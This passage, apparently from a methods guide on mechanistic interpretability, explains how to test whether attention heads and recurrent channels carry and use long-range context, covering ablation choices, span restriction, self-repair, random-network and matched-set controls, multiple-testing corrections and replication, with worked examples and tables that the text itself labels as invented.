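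A mismatch between weights and carried information is the first sign of relay. If a head gives almost no attention weight to tokens more than 50 positions back, but a change 500 tokens back alters its output considerably, the information probably reached it through the recent positions. The experimenter can check this by giving the head a mixture of inputs:

1. Run the network on the original text and on a version with the distant name changed, and save the residual stream entering the head's layer in both runs.
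2. Recompute the head's output with the changed run's stream at positions more than 50 tokens back, and the original stream at the last 50, including the current one. Any change in the output comes from direct reading.
3. Do the opposite, with the original stream at the old positions and the changed stream at the recent ones. Any change now comes from relay.

The next table shows invented results for two heads, as a fraction of the full change in output.

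| Old positions | Recent positions | Head E | Head F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed | Changed | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Changed | Original | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Original | Changed | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Head E depends on relayed information, while head F retrieves information directly from the distant text. The fractions need not add up to 1, because the softmax makes the attention weights on old and recent positions depend on each other. Relayed information can also change the head's query, and so change which positions it attends to. To separate this from a change in what the head retrieves, the experimenter can repeat the test with the attention weights fixed at their original values.

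For a recurrent channel, the corresponding split follows from the update rule. Let Δ stand for the difference between the two runs, and start counting just after the changed text. If the decay factors and writing strengths are the same in both runs,

Δh_t = (a_t × … × a_1) Δh_0 + Σ_j (a_t × … × a_(j+1)) b_j Δx_j

where j runs from 1 to t. The first term is what the channel itself has stored since the changed text, and the sum is what other layers have passed to it later. In Mamba the factors depend on the input, so the experimenter has to run the channel with the state from one run and the inputs from the other, as with the attention head.

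A transformer's first layer is a useful check on the mixed-input test. Each position there holds only its own token, so relay is impossible, and a result that shows relay in that layer means the experimenter has made a mistake.

### Present but not necessarily used

Even a well-controlled probe or a large effect from changing a word shows only that information is present. A probe is trained to find any combination of numbers in the activity that predicts the target, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, one encoding the current topic and one encoding a name from 500 tokens back. If every later layer multiplies the second number by zero, a probe can still recover the name perfectly, even though that number has no effect on any prediction.

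Information can also remain in the residual stream after the network last uses it, because an early layer's output stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, addresses this gap between presence and use. The experimenter trains a linear probe, removes from the activity everything the probe can read, and lets the rest of the network continue with what is left. If the probe reads a single direction w, the edited activity is

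h' = h − (w · h / w · w) w

which leaves nothing along w. Other directions may still contain the same information, so the experimenter trains a new probe on h' and repeats the process until probes do no better than chance. If the model's predictions then get worse, the network was probably using something in the removed directions.

Repeated removal may erase most of a small component's output. A probe for 20 names can use up to 20 directions, so three rounds could remove 60 of the 64 dimensions of a head's output, which is nearly the same as deleting the head. The experimenter should therefore check whether removing the same number of random directions does as much damage. The removed directions may also encode other information, such as the topic of the document, and non-linear traces of the name may remain.

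Chien and colleagues' own ablation illustrates that units with long memory can be less useful for prediction than other units. They removed ten "integrator" units, which had some of the longest timescales in the network. Averaged over all words, this reduced the probability of the correct word less than removing ten random units from the same layer did. It did more harm than the random removal only on the last word of each sentence, where the difference was small (0.34 standard deviations). Removing nine "controller" units, which had medium to long timescales and strong connections to other units, did more harm than random removal over all words and less on final words. Chien and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, and the last word of a sentence is only a rough substitute for a token that depends on distant context.

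## Removing a component or limiting its reach

Testing whether a network uses the information a component carries (claim 3) requires interfering with the component and measuring how the predictions change. The usual method is ablation, which replaces the component's output with an uninformative value. The measured effect depends heavily on the value chosen. A large effect doesn't show that distance matters, because ablation removes everything the component does, at every range.

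### What to put in the component's place

Suppose a memory head adds one number to the residual stream. The number is 9 if the character mentioned long ago was Pierre and 11 if it was Anna, and both names are equally common. Later layers convert the number minus 10 into log-odds and give the right name a probability of 0.95, so the loss is 0.05 nats.

| Ablation | Replacement | Here | Rise in loss (nats) | Question it answers |
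|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0 | 14.7 | What if the head and its usual constant output both vanish? |
| Mean | Average output over many texts | 10 | 0.64 | What does the variation around the average contribute? |
| Resample | Output on another text | 9 or 11 at random | 1.47 | What if the output belongs to the wrong text? |
| Optimal | Constant that gives the lowest loss | 10 | 0.64 | How well can the rest of the network do without this information? |

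The loss rises by 0.64 nats when the information about the name is removed, because the model then gives each name a probability of 0.5. Resampling raises the loss more because half the time it makes the model give a high probability to the wrong name. Zero lies far outside the head's normal range, and it makes later layers push the prediction overwhelmingly towards Pierre.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from a misleading replacement "spoofing". They use gradient descent to find the constant replacement that gives the lowest average loss. No replacement chosen without regard to the input can do better, so any extra harm under zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing.

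"Optimal ablation for interpretability" compared the methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Anna and Pierre went to the shop, Anna gave the apple to", where the model should answer "Pierre". For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of the effect of resampling and 33.0% of the effect of mean ablation. Most of the effect that the older methods measured on this task therefore came from spoofing.

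*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) points out that mean ablation replaces a component with a constant bias, whereas zero ablation deletes it. But the average can mislead too. If the head's average output were 10 and it also wrote 10 for a third character, mean ablation would insert that character's name. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that mean ablation can push a model outside its normal range and remove variation that the model depends on. It uses the method anyway, partly because a stricter test proved much harder to satisfy.

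Optimal ablation can mislead an experimenter who compares far-dependent and near-dependent tokens. If only 2% of tokens are far-dependent, a constant fitted to ordinary text will mostly suit the other 98%. The ablation then causes more spoofing on the far-dependent tokens, which can make the component look specialised in distant text. Fitting a separate constant for each class avoids this, provided the documents used for fitting are not also used in the test.

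Different ablation methods sometimes lead to the same conclusion. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model had learned to add one to every sum from examples in its prompt. Ablating a set of heads made it return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to each prompt. However, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Miller and colleagues that scores for sets of components can change substantially with the method, and tests its own sets of heads under several replacements. A sensible minimum is to use mean ablation and either optimal ablation or resampling.

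### Why full removal does not isolate distance

Most attention heads do several things. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) sorted the non-sink attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B by the operation it appeared to perform. The median head gave less than a quarter of this attention to its main operation. Removing a head because it attends far back will therefore usually remove some short-range operations too.

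Measuring the harm at several distances helps test whether heads specialise by distance. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. It ranked the heads in each block by mean attention distance and removed either the top or bottom quarter. Removing the long-distance heads did more harm, and the gap widened as the evidence moved further from the masked token.

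If these heads mattered only for some task unrelated to distance, the gap should have stayed about the same. But the intact models also did worse at longer distances, so predictions there may have been easier to disrupt. A test that changes only the component's reach avoids much of this ambiguity.

### Restricting the span

Span restriction leaves a component in place but prevents it from drawing on anything more than w tokens back. For an attention head, *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (2025) keeps the first few tokens and a recent window, and recomputes the softmax over those tokens alone:

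restricted output = Σ_j [ A_ij / (total weight on the kept tokens) ] v_j, summed over the kept tokens

A test that removes distant tokens has to keep the first few tokens because they include the attention sink. Suppose a head gives 0.50 of its weight to the sink, 0.30 to recent tokens and 0.20 to distant ones. Removing only the distant tokens raises the recent tokens' share to 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375. Removing the sink as well raises it to 1, more than triple the original share, so the test measures the effect of this increase as well as the loss of distant text.

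Even the increase from 0.30 to 0.375 is a side effect. An experimenter can avoid it by masking the distant weights after the softmax, which leaves the recent weights unchanged but reduces the total to 0.80. The experimenter can also keep all the weights and replace the distant tokens' value vectors with an average vector, which amounts to mean ablation of the distant part alone.

A recurrent channel allows an exact version. The state at token t − w contains everything the channel still holds from that token and earlier, and decay then multiplies it by the w factors that follow. Subtracting that part leaves only the last w inputs:

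restricted state = h_t − (a_t × … × a_(t−w+1)) h_(t−w)

A simpler method is to cap the decay factors at e^(−1/w), so that the retention time never exceeds w tokens. This is less precise because it weakens recent memory as well as distant memory. With a cap of 50 tokens, a channel whose factor was 0.999 keeps 2% of an input after 200 tokens instead of 82%, but it also keeps only 82% after 10 tokens instead of 99%.

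The invented results below show how limiting reach can distinguish two heads that look identical when each is removed entirely. The numbers are increases in loss, in nats.

| | Removed: far-dependent | Removed: near-dependent | Limited to 500 tokens: far-dependent | Limited to 500 tokens: near-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head G | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Head H | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

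Head G matters for far-dependent tokens because it reads distant text itself, whereas head H may relay distant information that an earlier layer has moved to recent positions. *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models* (2020), which trained heads to attend only to nearby tokens, notes that stacked layers can still encode longer-range relations this way.

To include relayed information, the experimenter can replace head H's output with its average over runs in which only the distant text differs. This removes whatever depends on that text, whether it reached the head directly or through nearer tokens. If head H is a relay, the model should then do much worse at predicting tokens that depend on distant text.

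### Restricting many heads at once

Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026), in *BOSCH*, restricted heads on a large scale to save memory in Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. They limited between a quarter and seven-eighths of the heads to a window of 1,024 tokens, without retraining. Their method searches for the best set of heads by trying restrictions and measuring how well the model still finds hidden items in long texts. They compared it with fixed rankings of heads from local to global, including two, DCAM and APL, based on earlier studies of BERT. These are the average scores of the 8-billion-parameter model on hidden-item tasks, where the unrestricted model scored 99.1%:

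| Share of heads restricted | APL ranking | DCAM ranking | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.0% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 67.6% | 84.4% | 90.3% |
| 75% | 13.0% | 22.6% | 72.7% |

The rankings identified a first quarter of heads that the model could do without at long range, but were much less reliable after that. The search had an advantage because it was tuned on the same kind of task, but it also did better on LongBench, scoring 41.8% at the halfway point against 33.0% for DCAM and 34.7% for APL.

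The unrestricted model scored 57.1% on LongBench, so restricting half the heads lowered performance much more there than on the hidden-item tasks. A model that can find a hidden item without a particular head reading distant text may still need that head to do so for other long documents.

The best set of heads to restrict also changed with the size of the set. Between 26% and 30% of the heads that the search restricted at the 25% level were not restricted at the 50% level. Some of this turnover may be due to chance in the search, but Ghaddar and colleagues attribute it to interactions between heads. The importance of a head's distant reading can depend on which other heads still have their full reach, so ranking heads one at a time may not predict the effect of restricting a group.

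### Extending reach and keeping only some components

The reverse test gives a short-range component a longer reach. An experimenter can widen the window in a model with sliding-window attention, or raise the decay factors in a recurrent channel, in the extreme case fixing them at 1. If a fast-decaying channel fails to use distant information only because its memory is short, lengthening that memory should improve predictions of tokens that depend on distant context.

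When an experimenter slows a channel's decay, only an improvement in the network's predictions is informative, because the later layers have never received old information from that channel and may be unable to use it. Slower decay also makes the stored state larger, which could disrupt the network by itself. The experimenter should therefore scale the output back to its usual size and check whether predictions get worse for tokens that depend on recent information.

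Another approach is to keep the supposed long-range components and ablate the rest, which tests whether they are sufficient. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) scores a set C as follows:

faithfulness = [ score with only C − score with nothing ] / [ score of the whole model − score with nothing ]

"Nothing" means that every component under study is ablated. Applying the same formula to the network with C removed gives what the paper calls completeness. A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the loss on far-dependent tokens is 0.9 in the intact model, 5.9 with all memory heads ablated, 1.9 with only the slow heads left and 4.4 with only the slow heads removed. The slow heads then have a faithfulness of 4.0 / 5.0 = 0.8 and a completeness of 1.5 / 5.0 = 0.3.

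The two scores can disagree. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a set of heads in a Llama model that preserved most of the accuracy when all the other heads were zeroed. Yet removing this set did much less harm than removing the heads the paper had identified as important. The paper suggests that other heads were redundant with the set, or that zeroing them had removed interference.

Keeping only a few heads also gives later layers very unusual input. A gentler way to test a claim about distance is to keep every component but restrict the span of all except the supposed long-range ones. The results of Ghaddar and colleagues can be read as such a test. Their 14-billion-parameter model scored 99.6% on the hidden-item tasks when unrestricted, 83.6% when a quarter of its heads had full reach, and 47.2% when only an eighth did.

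### Where to intervene

A component has several parts that an experimenter can change, and each change tests something different. These are the main choices for a recurrent channel:

| What the experimenter changes | What the channel loses | What harm would show |
|---|---|---|
| Output, set to an average | Everything it passes on, from any distance | The network uses the channel |
| Decay factors, capped | Old inputs and some recent ones | The network uses what the channel retains |
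| State, cleared at one token | Inputs up to that token | The network uses that earlier text |
| Step size in Mamba | A mixture, since it sets both decay and writing strength | The network uses the channel in some way |

A claim based on decay rates needs a test that changes the decay. If silencing a channel's output harms performance, the channel matters, but it may matter because of its recent contents. A channel may also be essential even if changing its decay has no effect. Different tests of the same component can give very different results. In Jiang and Zhang's work on Mamba-2, suppressing the heads' outputs did far more harm than disturbing an internal signal in the same heads. Airlangga and colleagues intervened on the decay factors themselves, which tests memory more directly than silencing the channels' outputs would have. In Mamba, a clean test of this kind overrides the decay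 factor but leaves the step size, and so the writing strength, unchanged.

### Self-repair

Removing a component can change what later components do, and some of those changes make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts that asked for facts. They removed one attention layer at a time by resampling and measured each layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer (the raw score that the softmax converts into a probability).

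"The Hydra Effect" gives examples in which removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more. The effect is named after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs normally lower the preferred answer's logit, but they lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so dropout cannot be the general explanation for self-repair.

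Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for individual heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

The direct effect is how much the head's own output adds to the logit. Suppose this is 0.5 and resampling reduces it to zero, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

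Self-repair, in which other components compensate for a removed head, has been found for many later-layer heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. This variation can make a head seem to specialise in distant information when it does not. If fast heads can replace a slow head on near-dependent tokens but not on far-dependent ones, removing the slow head will harm only the far-dependent tokens, even if it contributes equally to both in the intact network. The test would identify the tokens on which the network cannot replace the head, rather than all the tokens to which the head contributes.

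Some self-repair is a by-product of normalisation. Before the final prediction, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the stream, which makes every remaining contribution count for more. If S is the divisor before removal and S' the divisor afterwards,

change in logit = (S/S' − 1) × original logit + (S/S') × change in direct effect

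With an original logit of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S' of 1.02, the change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale can therefore reproduce the example above without any other component responding. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. They recommend either holding the divisor fixed during the test or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the stream most.

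They also describe "anti-erasure". If one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the earlier component also removes the subtraction. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3x, and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair.

### The counterweight argument

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much apparent repair happens because later units were already opposing the component in the intact network, and ablation merely releases that opposition. They call these units counterweights.

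They tested this on true and false statements in four models. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal that separated "True" from "False" answers. They varied this signal in steps by setting a dose λ, which is 1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at its value for the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 midway between the two. At each dose, they measured how much each later unit contributed to the right answer.

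A backup that switches on only after a failure should stay flat and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues found something closer to a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

A later unit with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of the 81 later units tested, 52 were counterweights and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well.

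A unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 in the intact network, so it looks dormant. When the signal drops to zero, its contribution becomes 0.5. In a removal experiment, the unit would look like a backup that became active, although it responds to the signal by the same rule throughout.

The choice of ablation also affects the dose. Suppose the main neuron has a value of 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Replacing its value with the average over both kinds sets it to 2, a dose of 0, which removes the signal. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron beyond its value for the false statement. Resampling gives a dose of 1 or −1 at random. Some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair may therefore come from experimenters unknowingly applying different doses.

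The evidence is still narrow, because most of it comes from a single task with two possible answers, and the straight line holds only between the two normal values. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the name task followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues accept that other components might be truly inactive until an ablation activates them.

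### When removal changes nothing

If removing a component has no effect, the component may be unused, or another part may be acting as its backup or counterweight. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the last two possibilities with toy cases in which a component normally adds u to the output. In the backup case, a later part adds nothing until the component fails, and then supplies u. In the counterweight case, the later part always subtracts whatever the component adds.

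| Output | Backup | Complete counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | u | 0 |
| Component removed | u | 0 |
| Later part removed | u | u |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |

With a backup, the intact network uses the component but would produce the same output without it, so the null result does not refute claim 3. With a complete counterweight, the component has no net effect on the output even in the intact network, so the null result is correct for that prediction. Removing both parts distinguishes the cases, because the output falls by u only if there was a backup. Real counterweights are usually partial, and removing the component then measures its net contribution.

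Removing components together makes sense when other evidence suggests that one matters but removing it alone does little, or when several appear to do the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the name task in GPT-2 small. Removing three heads that copy the right name reduced that name's lead over the wrong one by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

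The method in the paper finds such backups by measuring each remaining head's effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed:

growth = effect of removing the head after the main set is gone − effect of removing it from the intact network

An important head still scores near zero if its effect stays the same. Ranking heads by growth separated the known backups from the others far better than measurements on the intact network did. It scored 0.94, against 0.67 for the best of those measurements, on a scale where chance gives 0.5. Gong and colleagues then removed the main heads while holding the highest-ranked heads at their normal outputs, which sharply reduced the right name's lead. This shows that the heads' response sustained the behaviour, but not whether they were dormant backups or counterweights.

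The natural group of memory heads to test together is all those with similar reach. Suppose restricting either of two slow heads to 500 tokens raises the far-dependent loss by 0.05 nats, but restricting both raises it by 0.60. That is 0.50 nats more than the two separate increases combined, which shows that each head can largely compensate for the other at long range. These results would support the claim that the network uses the pair for distant text, but not the same claim about either head alone.

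## Controls and statistics that rule out chance and selection

Suppose removing four slow heads harms far-dependent tokens more than near-dependent ones. Removing four other heads from the same layers might do the same, or the experimenter may have picked these four because their results were the most extreme of several hundred. Ruling out these explanations takes several controls. The easiest is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network.

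### Random networks

In 2009, researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations while an MRI scanner recorded its brain. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper for the ICML 2026 conference, shows how chance correlations can appear in a BERT model with random weights. It takes 300 sentences from film reviews, averages each layer's activity over the tokens, and correlates the main directions of variation with whether the review is positive. Some correlations pass the usual 5% threshold, although the network has learned nothing about sentiment. The paper deliberately omits a correction for multiple tests, which these correlations would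 not be expected to survive.

A correction does not help when an effect is large compared with guessing but no larger than in a random network. For these cases the paper proposes running the whole analysis on B random networks and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. A single random network that scores as well as the trained one raises p to 0.095, so the test can easily miss a real difference. In a trained BERT, probes for sentiment beat guessing in every layer, but did not differ significantly from 20 random networks in any layer. Probes for parts of speech differed significantly from the random networks only in the middle layers. The sentiment probes' advantage over the random networks did grow in later layers, so a test with more random networks might have found a significant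 difference.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. A language model describes when each feature is active, and the feature's score depends on how well that description identifies the tokens that activate it. In Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, features from trained and randomised transformers often received similar scores, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced every token's input vector with fresh noise.

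In the randomised models, most features responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely using random baselines together with measures of how abstract a feature is.

A random network can still carry real information about its input, which limits what this baseline can refute. Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers largely preserve structure already in the text. Likewise, an untrained recurrent head that starts with slow decay stores distant input, and a probe may recover a name from 500 tokens back. If the probe does equally well on the trained head, training has not made the name easier to recover from that head. The trained head still carries the name, so claim 2 stands, and later layers may have learned to use that information.

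The choice of random network matters too. Heap and colleagues' randomised models kept the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix, and they resembled the trained models more closely than the models' original initialisations did. For a memory head, a useful control would keep the trained decay factors and randomise everything else, to show how much of a probe's success comes from decay alone. None of these networks is a good baseline for ablation, because their predictions are already so poor that removing a component can hardly make them worse.

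### Matched random sets

For ablation, the baseline is the effect of ablating randomly chosen components in the same trained network. This comparison helps distinguish the loss of a particular function from general damage. Each random set should match the tested set in the number of components, their layers and, as nearly as possible, the size of what the ablation removes.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) used two such controls on five early heads of GPT-2 small that write the current token's position into the residual stream. They found 20 directions that account for 88% of the variance in this positional output and removed them from the heads' outputs.

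| What they removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| The 20 directions, from the five heads | 0.0117 |
| The same directions, from heads that do not write to them | 0.0003 |
| 20 random directions | 0.0011 |

Adler and colleagues report a 38-fold effect compared with the heads that don't write to these directions. Compared with random directions, the ratio is about 11. Both controls remove less output than the real test does, because the other heads write little in those directions and 20 random directions out of 768 hold about 2.6% of a typical output. A stricter control would remove 20 directions that carry as much of the five heads' output as the tested ones but no information about position.

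Output size matters especially for slow memory heads, since their outputs can be much larger than those of fast heads. If no other heads have outputs as large, the experimenter can change the slow heads' outputs by less. Suppose replacing the slow heads' outputs with their averages moves the residual stream by 6 units, and doing the same to a random set of heads moves it by 2. Moving the slow heads' outputs only a third of the way to their averages would also move the residual stream by 2 units.

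A small network may have too few components for a matched set. The single-layer model with 15 memory heads has nine in its slow pool, which leaves only six for comparison, so the experimenter would have to test smaller groups of slow heads.

One random set of heads is rarely enough as a control. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, studied attention heads in a model that answers questions about images. They selected 12 sets of 100 heads by how much attention each head gave to the relevant part of the image. They forced each set's attention onto the region with the right answer in one run and onto a region with a wrong answer in another. The score was the difference in the probability of the right answer between the two runs. The 12 sets scored between −0.30 and 0.17, while individual random sets with the same number of heads in each layer scored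 between −0.34 and 0.84. Two earlier studies each relied on a single random draw, and one such draw could have made almost any of the 12 sets look better or worse than chance.

Random sets can also show that an experiment doesn't work on a particular model. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compared the effect of removing chosen directions with the median effect of five random removals. In one model, none of the two-direction removals differed detectably from a random one, so the paper treats the experiment as not meaningful for that model.

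### Specificity

Removing a set of components may harm performance on a task far more than removing random sets does, even if the set has no special connection to that task, because the set matters for every task. An experimenter can check for this by removing sets chosen for other tasks and seeing whether performance on the original task falls just as much.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared selected components with random ones in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each task, they ranked the attention heads and MLP blocks on 1,000 examples, using two methods, and kept the components that reached the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They then set these components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. On most tasks, this lowered accuracy more than zeroing a random set with the same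 number of heads and MLP blocks.

Their measure of specificity for task A is

gap = drop on A after removing A's set − average drop on A after removing the other tasks' sets

The gap averaged 0.7 percentage points with the first ranking method and 5.4 with the second. The sets overlapped heavily. In one Llama model, all six tasks shared 17 components, including 14 MLP blocks and one attention-sink head. When Li and Subramani used individual MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. But the neurons that mattered varied between examples. With the first method, the shared set covered about 4% of the neurons that mattered for a typical example, compared with 89% for heads and blocks.

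Addition was an exception. Removing only the components in its set that were not also in another task's set eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Whole heads and blocks can therefore be fairly specific to a task, but passing the random-set control is not enough to establish that they are.

For slow memory heads, near-dependent tokens already provide one comparison of this kind. The experimenter can also remove a set of heads chosen for an unrelated reason, such as their importance for completing rare words. If this harms predictions of far-dependent tokens as much as removing the slow heads does, those tokens are probably just sensitive to the loss of any important heads.

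Breaking the effect down by token type can also reveal a more specific role than the average suggests. In Adler and colleagues' experiment, the loss rose by 0.028 nats on tokens inside numbers and by 0.002 on punctuation. If far-dependent tokens include many numbers, heads like these could look long-range because of how they handle counting.

### Choosing on one dataset and testing on another

An experimenter who picks the heads with the largest measured effects tends to pick heads whose measurements were inflated by chance. Suppose a model has 448 heads, as GPT-J does, and none of them specialises. Each head's measured contrast is then noise, say with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats. The highest of the 448 values will be about 0.03 on average, and the top ten will average about 0.024. On new text, the same ten heads should average about zero. Choosing the heads on one set of documents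 and measuring their effect on another removes this bias.

The new text should preferably also be of a different kind. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that individual units could falsely appear to have a consistent meaning, and recommended testing on several datasets. Kadir and Sonntag selected heads using comic strips and everyday photographs and tested them on a third collection of images.

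They also checked how much the selection depended on the data. Sets chosen from two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99 of their 100 heads. Switching between comics and photographs kept a median of 84, but measuring attention from different tokens kept only 49. A set can therefore be very stable across samples and still depend heavily on how the experimenter defined the score. Li and Subramani's two ranking methods disagreed even more. Their sets for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the first method's sets for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

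Trying several cutoffs for a "slow" head and reporting the best one is another form of selection. It is better to report the effect at every cutoff and compare each with random sets of the same size, since the cutoff changes how many heads the set contains. When Li and Subramani required neurons to matter on 85% of examples instead of half, the sets became nearly empty and the measured effect fell from about 51 points to between 5 and 19. If the cutoff has to be chosen from results, those results should come only from the selection data.

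### Counting the tests

Testing 448 heads one at a time at the 5% level will give about 22 false positives even if no head specialises. If 40 heads pass, roughly half of them may have passed by chance.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each head needs a p-value below 0.05/448, or about 0.00011. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on until an adjusted value exceeds 0.05. An experimenter who can tolerate some errors may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the heads reported.

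These corrections also determine how many random sets a test needs. With R random sets the lowest possible p-value is 1/(R + 1), so a Holm or Bonferroni correction for m tests requires

R ≥ 20m − 1

for anything to reach 5%. Kadir and Sonntag tested 12 sets of heads. With 20 random sets each, the best corrected result would have been 12/21, or 0.57. For two of the sets they used 250 random ones. In a separate experiment that blocked attention to the image, both did more harm than all 250, which gives 12/251, or 0.048. Testing 448 heads separately in this way would take 8,959 random draws per head.

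Experimenters can avoid most of this problem by testing a single set of heads. If they define the slow heads by a rule fixed in advance, such as a retention time above 500 tokens, the claim about those heads needs only one test.

### Two groups or one continuum

Papers often sort components into local and global ones. *First Passage Attention* (2026), which proposes an attention design of the same name, counted 90 local, 22 middle and 32 global heads at one point in training, and 90, 20 and 34 at two later points. These stable counts don't show that the heads form separate groups, because a cutoff would also divide a smooth range of heads in stable proportions.

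A bimodality test checks whether a set of values has two peaks with a gap between them. Hartigan's dip test is a common choice:

1. Take the logarithm of every head's retention time and plot the share of heads below each value. This gives a curve that climbs from 0 to 1.
2. Find the single-peaked distribution whose curve stays closest to this one. The largest vertical distance between the two curves is the dip.
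3. Draw many samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which counts as single-peaked, and compute the dip of each. The share of these dips that are at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

Whether the heads appear to form groups depends on the scale. Suppose their retention times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 1,000 tokens, so there are no groups. Converting these times to decay factors puts 16% of the heads below 0.1, 51% above 0.9 and only 33% in between. A histogram of the decay factors would show two clear peaks caused entirely by the conversion. Logarithms of retention times are better for claims about distance, because they treat a step from 5 to 50 tokens like one from 50 to 500.

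In the 15-head model, the gap between the fast and slow pools is no wider, on a logarithmic scale, than a typical gap within the slow pool. The fast heads had retention times of up to 3 tokens and the slow heads started at 5, a ratio of 1.7. The nine slow heads ranged from 5 to 322 tokens, so the average ratio between neighbours was also 1.7.

With fifteen heads, a dip test can detect only a very wide gap between groups. Even with many heads, failing to find two peaks does not prove that there is one group, because two bell curves of equal size and width merge into a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

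Two peaks in the distribution of retention times would not show that the heads fall into two groups by function either. To check this, the experimenter can remove each head in turn, measure the effect on far-dependent tokens, and plot that effect against the head's retention time. A sharp step suggests two groups, while a steady slope suggests a continuum. Claim 5 could hold in either case.

### What counts as a replication

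A result can hold up on new texts but fail for other heads of the same kind or in another trained model. The unit of replication is whatever the experimenter varied to calculate the uncertainty. Kadir and Sonntag report that heads selected by the attention from the question's words were more necessary than heads selected by the attention from the prompt's last token (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰). Their unit was the test item, and they had 400 items. The p-value is therefore strong evidence that the difference would recur with new items in the same model, but it provides no evidence about other models, which they tested separately.

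The number of tokens overstates how much evidence the texts provide. If 10,000 tokens that depend on distant context come from 40 novels, and a few names account for many of them, the unit of analysis should be the novel. A bootstrap draws 40 novels at random with replacement, recalculates the contrast, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the 95% confidence interval.

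Replicating over heads means testing several separate groups of slow heads. A claim about how an architecture behaves requires tests on separately trained models. Checkpoints from one run, such as the three in *First Passage Attention*, share their starting weights and most of their training, so they count as one model.

A few studies have compared explanations from separately trained models. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) used ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights. Its own method gave more consistent results across the ten than gradient-based methods. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compared pairs of identical classifiers trained from different starting weights, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites it as evidence that changing the starting weights can radically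 alter an explanation.

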